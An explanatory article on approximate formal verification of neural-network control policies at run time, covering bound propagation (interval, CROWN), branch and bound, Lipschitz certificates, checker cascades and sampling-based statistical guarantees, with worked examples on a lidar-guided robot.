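# Approximate formal verification of neural network policies at run time

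## What does it mean to verify a policy while it runs?

Run-time verification of a neural network policy means checking, while an agent is operating, that the network choosing its actions follows a stated rule. The *policy* is the network itself, a function that takes in what the agent observes (distances, speeds, camera images) and outputs an action. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network's weights by trial and error until the agent scores well. A policy that scores well can still fail on rare inputs, and an engineer cannot tell when by reading its weights. Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried, while *formal verification* is a mathematical proof that the rule holds for every input in some set, usually an infinite one.

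An exact proof of this kind can take minutes or days, while the agent may have only a tenth of a second between decisions, its *control interval*. Researchers have therefore developed approximations that either fit into this interval or do most of the computation before the agent starts running. A program called a *runtime monitor* runs alongside the agent, applies these approximations, and returns a verdict of safe, unsafe or unknown. If the verdict is unsafe or unknown, a *fallback controller* takes over. This is a simpler program that engineers already trust, and on a wheeled robot it may only brake.

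### A robot, an obstacle and a rule

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small navigation task. A robot steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Its policy receives these distances and information about the goal, then scores three actions: forward, left and right. The robot carries out the action with the highest score. The rule is that when an obstacle is directly ahead, "forward" must not get the highest score.

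The sensor is slightly inaccurate, so suppose each distance can be wrong by up to 2 centimetres. If the beam pointing ahead reads 40 centimetres, the true distance lies anywhere from 38 to 42, and every other beam has the same margin of error. The possible combinations form a box centred on the measured values, with one dimension per input. Running the network once shows what the policy does at the measured values, but a proof is needed to cover the rest of the box. A policy might turn left at 40.0 centimetres and drive on at 40.7, so the robot would avoid the obstacle only because the sensor happened to read 40.0.

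A *property* puts the rule in a form that a computer can check. It has two parts: a set X of inputs, and a set Y of outputs that the rule allows for all of them. With x̄ for the measured input and ε for the largest sensor error, the robot's property is

X = { x : |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i }

Y = { y : max(y_left, y_right) > y_forward }

Verifying a policy f means determining whether f(x) lies in Y for every input x in X, which is how *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states the general problem. An input x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y is a *violation*. Many programs search for a violation and report the result in terms from logic, "SAT" if they have found one and "UNSAT" if none exists, so "UNSAT" is the desired result.

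### Why exact answers take so long

Most of the networks in this literature consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is either on or off. Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding a violation becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But the pattern can change across the box. If n units can be either on or off within it, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns to consider, or about a billion for 30 units. Sälzer and Lange (2022) traced the difficulty to this choice of pattern in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

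The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that even a cleverer algorithm could not, in general, get around the patterns unless a vast family of other hard problems also has fast solutions, which few computer scientists expect. Guy Katz and colleagues set out the first proof in 2017. It turns a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values for a list of variables that make every clause in a formula true, where each clause is an "or" of three terms. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) computes "a or b or c", since it equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the clauses equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true. If that number is declared a forbidden output, the network has a violation exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier would also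 solve the puzzle fast. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in how the original proof handled real-valued inputs, and closed them. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the question stays NP-complete even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, with a plain box like the robot's as the input set. The paper also considers applying one network repeatedly, as a controller does in a loop. If the number of steps may be exponentially large in the length of the problem's description, the question becomes NEXP-complete, a far harder class. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

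These statements describe the worst case, and actual instances are often easier. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, has become a standard benchmark; each of its networks has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ran a leading verifier on five of these networks. It took about 8 seconds to find a violation in a network that had one, and 74 and 85 seconds to prove that the other two had none. Those checks covered a wide range of flight situations. A box of sensor noise is much smaller and leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, which makes it feasible to check a single decision on board.

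A yes-or-no answer also leaves out how widespread the violations are. The *violation rate* is the share of X, by volume, on which the policy breaks the rule, and computing it exactly is even harder than answering yes or no. In the translation from logic puzzles, each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violation, so counting violations also counts solutions. Marzari, Corsi and their co-authors concluded that the counting problem is #P-complete, where #P is the counterpart of NP for counting. Listing all the violations is at least as hard, since a complete list yields the count. Their exact method repeatedly splits the input set in half until each piece is either entirely safe or entirely in violation. On small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, it took 196 to 234 minutes with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours with five. A lidar can easily supply dozens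 of inputs.

### What changes when the check moves into operation

Verification before deployment has to cover every state the agent might meet, because nobody yet knows which ones it will meet. Verification at run time has much less to check, because it can follow the path the system actually takes. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives a rough calculation for a checker that lays a grid over the state space and needs 100 points along each axis. In six dimensions, the full grid has 100⁶, or one trillion, points, while a grid laid only along the system's path needs about 100. The paper adds that even on an endless run, the states a system visits fill a negligible share of the whole space.

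Using the current readings also reduces the work of verification. Before deployment, "an obstacle is ahead" covers a huge set of distances, angles and goal positions. At run time, the monitor centres the box on the current readings and only has to allow for noise.

But the proof covers very little. A "safe" verdict in this corridor is no evidence about the next one, and a buyer cannot learn from any run of such verdicts how often the robot will have to brake. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), describe the limit in general terms. Model checking, the classical technique for verifying a system in advance, examines all executions of a model. A monitor observes only the part of one execution that has already happened, so it needs a third verdict besides "true" and "false", written "?", for cases that the observations leave open. If the rule is that the robot never collides,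 the verdict after ten minutes without a collision is still "?", unless an analysis of the system has ruled out every continuation that ends in a crash. Bollig therefore treats offline analysis as the way to construct a monitor, not as something a monitor replaces.

Run-time verification also leaves little time to respond to a flaw in the policy. When the monitor detects one, the obstacle is already in front of the robot, so the result is useful only if it arrives within the control interval and the fallback controller can still act on it.

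### Three different jobs

The most direct way to verify a policy while it runs is to check a decision before the robot executes it. This *step-wise check* answers the question about X and Y set out above, but it doesn't model what happens afterwards, so a left turn can pass and still take the robot into a dead end where every action causes a collision. Marzari and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, as small errors add up.

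A *look-ahead check* is a separate task that predicts the next few seconds. It uses a description of how the robot moves and what its surroundings may do to work out all the states that could follow within a short horizon. Henzinger and colleagues suggest the time a vehicle needs to stop as a natural horizon. Their monitor predicts a region of states and then tests a *barrier function* there. This is a function of the state, and if it meets certain conditions, the system provably cannot leave a safe set.

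A monitor can also characterise how risky the current region is by estimating the violation rate, the share of the box's volume where the policy chooses an unsafe action. A step-wise check returns "unsafe" whether the policy chooses "forward" on a ten-thousandth of the box or on half of it, though an operator might reasonably slow down in the first case and stop in the second. The violation rate equals the chance of a wrong decision only if all readings in the box are equally likely, and real sensor errors may cluster near zero or be biased in one direction.

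### Which way an approximation errs

The robot's margin is the score for "forward" minus the higher of the two turning scores. The property holds if this margin is negative for every input in the box. The *reachable set* is the set of all outputs the network can produce from inputs in the box, but checking this property requires only the range of margins.

Suppose the true margin runs from −0.9 to −0.1, so the policy never drives forward. An *over-approximation* is a set that contains the whole reachable set and perhaps more. Bound propagation computes one by pushing the entire box through the network one layer at a time, and it might return a range from −1.4 to +0.3. Part of that range is positive, so the monitor cannot confirm the property and the robot brakes unnecessarily, which is a false alarm. However, an over-approximation cannot hide a violation. If the true margin reached +0.05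 somewhere, the computed range would also include +0.05.

An *under-approximation* contains only part of the reachable set. Running the policy on a thousand random readings from the box gives one. Suppose the margin reaches +0.05 in only one small corner of the box, and the highest value among the thousand samples is −0.02. A monitor that answered "safe" on this evidence would miss a violation. A positive sample, however, would prove a violation, because the network would have chosen "forward" on a reading in the box. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, classify this kind of search as falsification, which is good for finding faults but gives no guarantee when it finds none.

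A check is *sound* if its "safe" verdict is never wrong, given its stated assumptions. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns "safe" or "unsafe" rather than "unknown". Liu and colleagues also require its "unsafe" verdict to be correct. Checks based on over-approximation are typically sound and incomplete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines the terms slightly differently, calling a method complete if it can prove every true property, and notes that usage varies across the field.

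Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A monitor that always returned "unknown" would be sound, but the robot would never move. The guarantee also depends on the monitor's assumptions. If the lidar is off by 5 centimetres when the monitor allows for 2, the true distances may lie outside the box the monitor checks, and the guarantee does not cover them.

### Checking a rule and checking familiarity

Many programs called runtime monitors measure whether an input resembles the training data, without checking any property. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built one for image classifiers. After training, they fed the training images through the network again and recorded, for each correctly classified image, which ReLUs in a layer near the output were on and which were off. In operation, the monitor compares a new image's pattern with those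 recorded for the class the network chose, and issues a warning if the new pattern differs from all of them in more than γ places.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the monitor with γ = 2 flagged 0.6 per cent of the validation images, and the network had misread 31.66 per cent of those. The network's overall error rate was 1.19 per cent, so the monitor flagged only about one in six of its errors. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 7.66 per cent of all images, including roughly two in three of the errors, but the network had read about nine in ten of the flagged images correctly.

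Cheng and colleagues call their method sound, meaning that any pattern it reports as unseen is absent from the training data. This does not establish whether the decision is right. Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* describes a later version that computes guaranteed worst-case neuron values during the monitor's construction, to reduce false alarms from slight changes to an input. Despite this formal step, it still tests for resemblance to the training data.

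*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right. This set can exclude inputs that resemble the training data and include inputs that don't. The robot may have met a wall at 40 centimetres a thousand times in training and still have learned to drive towards it. A monitor that checks only whether inputs are familiar would raise no warning. In an oddly shaped room, the same monitor may raise a warning even though the policy turns away correctly.

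These detectors exist because properties are sometimes impossible to write down. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) contrasts them with traditional safety monitors, which verify predefined safety properties. The traditional approach works when engineers can measure the relevant states and formalise the hazards, but it is much harder to apply to a network that finds a runway in a camera image, because the inputs are pixels and a rule about neuron values would mean little for the aircraft's safety. The name of a method does not reliably indicate which kind it is. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler et al., 2025) uses the term "runtime verification" for a framework whose monitors rely largely on surrogates, such as detectors of shifts in the data, because inputs in operation arrive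 without the correct answers.

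## How can one decision be checked with guaranteed bounds in the time available?

If engineers can write the rule as a property, a monitor can check a decision by bounding the network's output over the box of possible readings and comparing the bounds with the outputs the property allows. Computing the bounds takes most of the time. Faster methods give looser bounds, which can fail to prove that a safe decision is safe.

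The comparison is simplest when the property depends only on the sign of one number. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) notes that one extra layer, which subtracts one score from another, is enough for this. For the robot facing an obstacle, the layer could output the score for "left" minus the score for "forward". If the lower bound on this difference is above zero, the policy never chooses "forward" in the box. A positive lower bound on "right" minus "forward" would prove the same thing, so the monitor needs only one of the two proofs.

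Bounding the difference between two scores also works better than bounding each score separately. Suppose that across the box "forward" varies between 2 and 6 and "left" varies between 2.5 and 6.5, but "left" is always exactly 0.5 higher. The two ranges overlap, so they can't establish which score is higher, whereas the constant difference of 0.5 shows that "left" is higher throughout the box.

### Interval propagation

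The simplest way to bound the output is to replace every number in the network with an interval. A layer multiplies its inputs a by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. If the inputs lie between l and u, the result z = Wa + b lies between

lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A positive weight contributes least when its input is lowest, and a negative weight contributes least when its input is highest. The ReLU then turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Repeating this for each layer takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

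Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli give an example small enough to follow by hand. Their network has two inputs, two hidden layers with two ReLUs each, and one output y:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂

a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

z₃ = 4a₁ − 2a₂ and z₄ = 2a₁ + a₂

y = −2·ReLU(z₃) + ReLU(z₄)

The observation is (0, 1) and each input can be off by up to 2, so x₁ runs from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3. The first layer gives z₁ between −5 and 7 and z₂ between −10 and 18. After the ReLUs, a₁ lies between 0 and 7 and a₂ between 0 and 18. This gives z₃ between −36 and 28, z₄ between 0 and 32, and the output between −56 and 32.

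An exact solver finds that the output y ranges from −33 to about 18.9. If the property requires y to stay above −40, it holds, but a monitor that has only the interval lower bound of −56 must return "unknown".

The interval is too wide because each step treats its inputs as if they could vary independently. Reaching −56 would require ReLU(z₃) to be 28 while z₄ is 0. The first condition requires a₁ = 7 and the second requires a₁ = 0, so no input can satisfy both. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

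### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the quantities depend on each other. It carries a linear formula through the network where interval propagation carries only two numbers. The ReLUs are the obstacle, since they aren't linear. A unit that stays on or stays off throughout the box needs no approximation. If a unit's input z can have either sign, with l < 0 < u, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

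αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be anything from 0 to 1.

CROWN, a widely used method of this type, works backwards from the output. For a lower bound on y, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. In the small network, z₄ is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. ReLU(z₃) has the coefficient −2, so CROWN uses the upper line, 0.4375z₃ + 15.75. This gives

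y ≥ −0.875z₃ + z₄ − 31.5 = −1.5a₁ + 2.75a₂ − 31.5

The next step back applies the same rule to the first layer. The coefficient of a₁ is negative, so CROWN uses a₁ ≤ 0.583z₁ + 2.917. The coefficient of a₂ is positive, and with α = 0 the lower line is simply a₂ ≥ 0. The result depends only on the inputs:

y ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875

A linear function is lowest at a corner of the box. If the box has centre x̄ and half-width ε, the minimum of c·x + d is c·x̄ − ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …) + d, which here is −42. The same procedure with the lines swapped gives an upper bound of about 24.3.

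CROWN has removed most of the slack, but its lower bound of −42 is still below −40, so the property is true but remains unproved. The bound combines a₁ = 7 with a₂ = 0. In this box, a₁ reaches 7 only at the corner (2, 3), where a₂ is 6 and the output is −12. The crude lower line a₂ ≥ 0 ignores this relationship between a₁ and a₂.

If CROWN keeps the interval bounds for the hidden units, choosing the best slope α raises the final bound from −42 to about −40.7, which is still too low to prove the property. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also optimises the bounds on the hidden units, according to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. On the small network, this lowers the upper limit on z₃ from 28 to 24.5 and raises the final bound to −36.75, which proves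 the property. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli instead tighten the hidden bounds by random sampling, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

### Splitting the box

Another remedy is to cut the box into pieces and bound each piece separately. In a smaller piece, more ReLUs stay on one side of zero, and the lines around the others fit more closely. *Branch and bound* computes a bound for each piece and, if the bound doesn't prove the property there, cuts the piece in two and repeats the process on both halves. It can also run the network on individual points, and a single violation disproves the property for the whole box.

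Two cuts are enough for the small network. The lower bounds below again use CROWN with α = 0, and x₁ always ranges from −2 to 2.

| Range of x₂ | Interval bound | CROWN bound | Result with CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 3 (whole box) | −56 | −42 | cut at 1 |
| −1 to 1 | −40 | −30 | proved |
| 1 to 3 | −56 | −42 | cut at 2 |
| 1 to 2 | −48 | −36 | proved |
| 2 to 3 | −46 | −31.1 | proved |

The three proved pieces cover the whole box, so y stays above −40 everywhere. In the last piece, z₂ is always positive, so a₂ equals z₂, which removes one source of error. Interval propagation fails on all three pieces, though only narrowly on the first, and would need further cuts.

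A verifier can also split on a hidden unit, handling the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. The number of on-off patterns is finite, so the search eventually finishes, but in the worst case it takes far too long to be useful. Cutting the input box works well for policies with few inputs. With dozens of lidar beams, halving every side once would produce billions of pieces, so the verifier must choose its cuts carefully or split on hidden units.

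The pieces do not depend on each other, so the method is well suited to graphics processors. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The calculation can also include more than the policy. Adding a formula for the robot's motion, for example, lets the verifier bound the next state as well as the next action.

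### What happens at the deadline

Branch and bound can stop at any time and still give a valid result, because the lowest bound among the current pieces is a sound lower bound for the whole box. If time runs out after the first cut in the example, that bound is still −42, but the monitor has proved the property for half the box, so the violation rate is at most one half.

That partial result does not justify a "safe" verdict, because a sensor reading could come from the undecided half, where one violation is enough to break the property. Li and colleagues show how to set a time limit in α,β-CROWN, which returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" at the time limit means either that a violation exists but the search has not reached it, or that the property holds but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The monitor cannot distinguish the two, so it has to hand over to the fallback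 controller either way.

The verifier's deadline must also leave the fallback controller time to act. If the control interval is 100 milliseconds and the fallback controller needs 20 milliseconds to start braking, then running the policy, preparing the box and verifying the decision must together take at most 80 milliseconds.

Braking after an "unknown" may not resolve the problem, because a stationary robot keeps receiving almost the same readings and may get "unknown" again. But the robot is no longer approaching the obstacle, so the monitor could continue the search past the original deadline.

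### How long current verifiers may take

The annual verification competition gives an idea of the time that researchers allow for small control networks. Ladner and colleagues list the number of queries in each benchmark and the total time available for them, which gives these averages:

| Benchmark in 2026 | Inputs | Parameters | Average time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | about 116 seconds |
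| cersyve (certificates for control systems) | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | about 90 seconds |
| LSNC (stability of neural controllers) | 6 | 275 | about 27 seconds |

A verifier may finish well before these limits, but the competition gives developers little reason to make it fast enough for a control interval. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers dropped the speed bonus that year, and the 2026 competition did not restore it. A proof after 20 seconds earns the same ten points as one after 20 milliseconds, while a timeout or an "unknown" earns none. Most entrants in 2026 also chose a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot of hardware for a small robot.

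Verifiers are still getting faster. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team let its verifier discard the parts of pieces that it had already proved safe. The team reports that this can cut total running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system settles down.

Competition queries also often cover much larger boxes than a runtime monitor has to check, and smaller boxes can be much easier to verify. In the small network, if each input has an error of at most 0.1 instead of 2, three of the four hidden units are on throughout the box and the fourth is off. The network then reduces to y = x₁ + 6x₂, and a single CROWN pass gives the exact range, 5.3 to 6.7, without any cuts. A designer therefore cannot tell from the competition limits whether a verifier would finish in time on board, and has to measure this on the robot's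 own computer, with boxes as large as the robot's actual sensor error.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A monitor can avoid propagating bounds altogether if it knows how quickly the network's output can change. A *Lipschitz constant* L is a limit on this rate: if two inputs are a distance ε apart, the outputs differ by at most L·ε. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains how this leads to a certificate for a network that chooses the option with the highest score. Let m_j(x) be the lead of the chosen option over a rival j, and let L_j be a Lipschitz constant for that lead. The choice cannot change within a distance ε of x if, for every rival,

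m_j(x) > L_j · ε

The constants come from the network's weights. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, and a weight matrix W increases it by at most a factor of ‖W‖, its spectral norm. The product of all the layers' norms is therefore a valid constant for the network, and engineers can compute it before deployment. The certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reuses its stored constants for every new output.

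During operation, the monitor only runs the network once, subtracts the scores and makes a few comparisons. Murray's certifier accounts for rounding errors and takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. It covered a test set of 500,000 inputs. On the networks in Murray's comparison, it was more than ten times as fast as ERAN, a verifier that propagates bounds and also accounts for rounding.

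This bound is quick to compute but very loose. The small network's three weight matrices have norms of about 5.02, 4.70 and 2.24, so L is at most 52.8. The output at the centre of the box is 6, and the corners of the original box are 2.83 from the centre, so the lower bound is 6 − 52.8 × 2.83, or about −143. The table compares each method's output ranges for the original box and the smaller one.

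| Method | Inputs off by up to 2 | Inputs off by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −33 to 18.9 | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| CROWN (α = 0) | −42 to 24.3 | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| Intervals | −56 to 32 | 4.7 to 7.3 |
| Lipschitz constant | −143 to 155 | −1.5 to 13.5 |

Part of the loss comes from multiplying the norms. The product covers the case where every layer amplifies an input change as much as it can, but the change that one layer amplifies most is usually not the one the next layer amplifies most. The small network's steepest actual slope is about 30.4, well below 52.8. The constant is also global, so the monitor applies the steepest slope everywhere, even though the slope within the smaller box is only about 6.1.

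The shape of the input set makes the check more conservative still. These constants normally use straight-line distance, so the certificate covers a ball. When each sensor reading has its own error limit, the possible inputs form a box, and the ball must reach the box's corners to cover it. For a lidar with 30 beams, each wrong by up to 2 centimetres, the radius must be 2 × √30, or about 11 centimetres. This ball includes many combinations of readings that the error limits rule out.

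The loose bound can still be good enough. In the smaller box, it easily proves that the output stays above −40. A policy that strongly prefers turning when a wall is close may pass the Lipschitz check most of the time, and the slower methods would then be needed only for decisions with narrow margins.

### A cascade of checkers

Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, combine fast and slow checks in this way. Their property is *local robustness*: the network must make the same choice for every input within a distance ε of the current one. The cascade has three stages:

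1. A fast over-approximate check tries to prove the property. If it succeeds, the verdict is "safe" and the process ends.
2. If the proof fails, a fast search looks for a counterexample, an input within ε that changes the network's choice. If it finds one, the verdict is "unsafe".
3. If both fail, an exact solver runs until it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

In the experiments, the first stage is a Lipschitz check. The second is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction most likely to change the network's choice and moves it back into the permitted region whenever it leaves. The third is Marabou, a solver for the exact problem.

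The cascade does not depend on how the individual checkers work, so engineers could replace any of them or check a different property. They would need a different property for the robot, because a policy that steadily drives towards the wall would pass a local robustness check, while one that switches between left and right would fail even though both turns are allowed.

Mangal and Păsăreanu included the exact stage to avoid unnecessary alarms. A monitor with only the first stage would have to treat every failed proof as a possible violation and call the fallback controller, which may mean stopping the system or asking a person to decide. They consider this highly undesirable for an autonomous system. They also argue that the exact solver, though slow, would rarely have to run.

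They tested the idea on two networks. The first classifies MNIST digits and has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 ReLUs. The second uses vehicle data and measurements such as eye movements and heart rate to estimate how alert a driver is, and has hidden layers of 50, 100, 35 and 11 ReLUs. It comes from SafeSCAD, a project on cars that sometimes ask the driver to take over. The table gives the share of inputs that each stage settled.

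| Network and distance ε | Inputs | Proved by fast check | Counterexample from fast search | Settled by exact solver | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10,000 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 10,000 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| SafeSCAD, 0.05 | 11,819 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
| SafeSCAD, 0.15 | 11,819 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.90% | 1.23% |

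Some inputs stayed unresolved because Marabou handles only linear constraints, so it cannot represent a ball exactly. Mangal and Păsăreanu ran it on two boxes, one just inside the ball and one just around it. A counterexample in the inner box is also in the ball, and a proof for the outer box also covers the ball. If the outer box has a counterexample but the inner box has none, the input stays unresolved. The robot's property already uses a box, so it would not have this problem.

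The results support the claim that the exact solver, Marabou, runs on only a minority of inputs, from under 1 per cent to about 12 per cent. They are much weaker evidence that it is worth including. In three of the four experiments, every input that Marabou settled had a counterexample. In the fourth, SafeSCAD at 0.05, it proved robustness for only 0.02 per cent of the inputs, or about two of them. The exact stage therefore prevented about two unnecessary alarms in more than 43,000 checks across all four experiments. A cascade that stopped after the second stage and called the fallback controller for unresolved inputs would have made almost the same decisions.

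This may be partly due to how the networks were trained. Both came from GloRo Nets, a training method that uses the same Lipschitz check to reward robustness, so the fast check suited them unusually well and left few robust inputs for Marabou to verify. On a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning, the Lipschitz bound would probably be looser, and the exact stage might prevent many more alarms. Mangal and Păsăreanu also consider the counterexamples useful, since Marabou found some that the gradient search had missed.

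The cascade suits a control loop only if it runs fast enough, and the paper gives percentages but no times. If each fast stage took 10 milliseconds and the exact solver took 10 seconds, the average time per input would be about 0.09 seconds for MNIST at 0.3 and about 1 second for SafeSCAD at 0.05. Even the first average is misleading, because nearly all inputs would finish within 20 milliseconds and a few would take 10 seconds. An agent with a control interval of 0.1 seconds would have to interrupt the exact solver on those few inputs and treat them as "unknown".

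### Shorter cascades and easier networks

A cascade without an exact stage may therefore suit a control loop better. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it tries CROWN and then CROWN with optimised slopes, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. Its developer built it as a baseline for other tools, but each stage does a limited amount of work, so its running time is much easier to predict than that of an exhaustive search.

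Engineers can also save time by checking a property in parts. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) compare a classifier's chosen class with one rival at a time and use tighter, slower bounds only for the rivals that faster bounds can't rule out. On an MNIST network, this certified as many correctly classified images as their slowest method and reduced the average time by up to 86.3 per cent. A policy with many possible actions could benefit in the same way, since usually only one or two actions score close enough to the best one to need the slower bounds.

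All these cascades apply several checkers to one network. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) proves that it is unsound to apply one checker to several networks in turn and use the first answer it certifies. A certificate for the second network covers only that network's answers. At a slightly different input, the first network might pass the check and give another answer, so the combined system could change its decision within the certified region.

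Training can make the quick checks succeed more often. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) includes approximate verification in the training of a policy, so that the finished network satisfies its specification and has bounds that are easy to compute. In numerical experiments with a unicycle model and a six-dimensional quadrotor model, the trained policies met their specifications and were quick to verify. According to the paper, this speed is important for runtime monitoring because the specifications may change while the system is operating.

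## What does a check by random sampling guarantee?

A monitor can also check a decision by running the policy on n random inputs from the box, without computing bounds. It takes the smallest and largest outputs as an estimate of the reachable set. The verdict is "safe" if all the sampled outputs are allowed and "unsafe" if any is forbidden, since a single forbidden output proves a violation.

Like any under-approximation, random sampling can miss violations. But statistics can bound how much of the box the missed violations occupy, and this bound doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs.

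### How many samples it takes

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying result, on what he called tolerance limits, in 1942. It involves two numbers. The *covered fraction* R is the share of the box for which the estimated limit holds. The *confidence* α is the probability, over the random draw of samples, that the limit holds for at least that share.

Suppose the property requires the output to stay above some value, so that only the smallest output matters. Rank all inputs in the box by their output and mark the lowest 0.5 per cent. If at least one sample lands in the marked part, its output is no higher than any output in the unmarked part, so the smallest sampled output is a valid lower limit for at least 99.5 per cent of the box. The check can overstate its coverage only if all n samples miss the marked part. Each sample misses it with probability R = 0.995, which gives

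α = 1 − Rⁿ

n = ln(1 − α) / ln(R)

For R = 0.995 and α = 0.999, n is 1,378.1, so the monitor needs 1,379 samples. The same calculation applies to a yes-or-no verdict. If the policy violates the property on more than 0.5 per cent of the box, the chance that all 1,379 samples satisfy the property is below 0.1 per cent.

| Covered fraction R | Confidence α | Samples n |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 459 |
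| 99.5% | 99.9% | 1,379 |
| 99.5% | 99.9999% | 2,757 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 6,905 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 69,075 |

Increasing confidence in the guarantee takes far fewer extra samples than increasing its coverage. Doubling the number of samples cuts the chance of a false guarantee from one in a thousand to one in a million, but shrinking the uncovered fraction to a tenth of its size takes ten times as many samples.

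The formula gives the confidence for only one end of the output range. Marzari and colleagues, whose verifier PT-LiRPA builds on Wilks's result, apply it to both ends at once, which overstates the confidence. For the whole range from the smallest to the largest output, the confidence is 1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ. This is 99.2 per cent with 1,379 samples, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes 1,843. A property that depends only on the sign of one number needs only one end of the range.

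The confidence describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular "safe" verdict is right. If every box the robot met had a violation rate of 0.6 per cent, about one check in 4,000 would still return "safe". The claim of 99.5 per cent coverage would be false in each of those cases, because the true coverage would be 99.4 per cent.

### A false claim that usually passes

The small network from the bounding examples shows that the uncovered fraction can contain inputs that violate a claim. Its two inputs range over a square with sides of length 4. Its output runs from −33 to about 18.9, so the claim "the output stays above −32.5" is false.

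The lowest output occurs at the input (2, 1.5), on the edge of the square. The inputs that break the claim form a small triangle there, with corners at about (2, 1.42), (2, 1.54) and (1.97, 1.48). Its area is 0.0018, and the square's is 16, so the violation rate is about 0.0113 per cent. The chance that 1,379 samples all miss the triangle is

(1 − 0.000113)¹³⁷⁹ ≈ 0.856

The monitor would classify this box as safe about 86 times in 100. The statistical guarantee would still hold, because it requires only that at least 99.5 per cent of the box is safe, and 99.989 per cent is. Finding the triangle with 99.9 per cent confidence would take about 61,300 samples.

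If the robot stands still and the monitor draws new samples for each check, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of ten checks will find the triangle. If the monitor instead reuses the same random offsets to save time and the first check misses the triangle, the other nine will miss it too.

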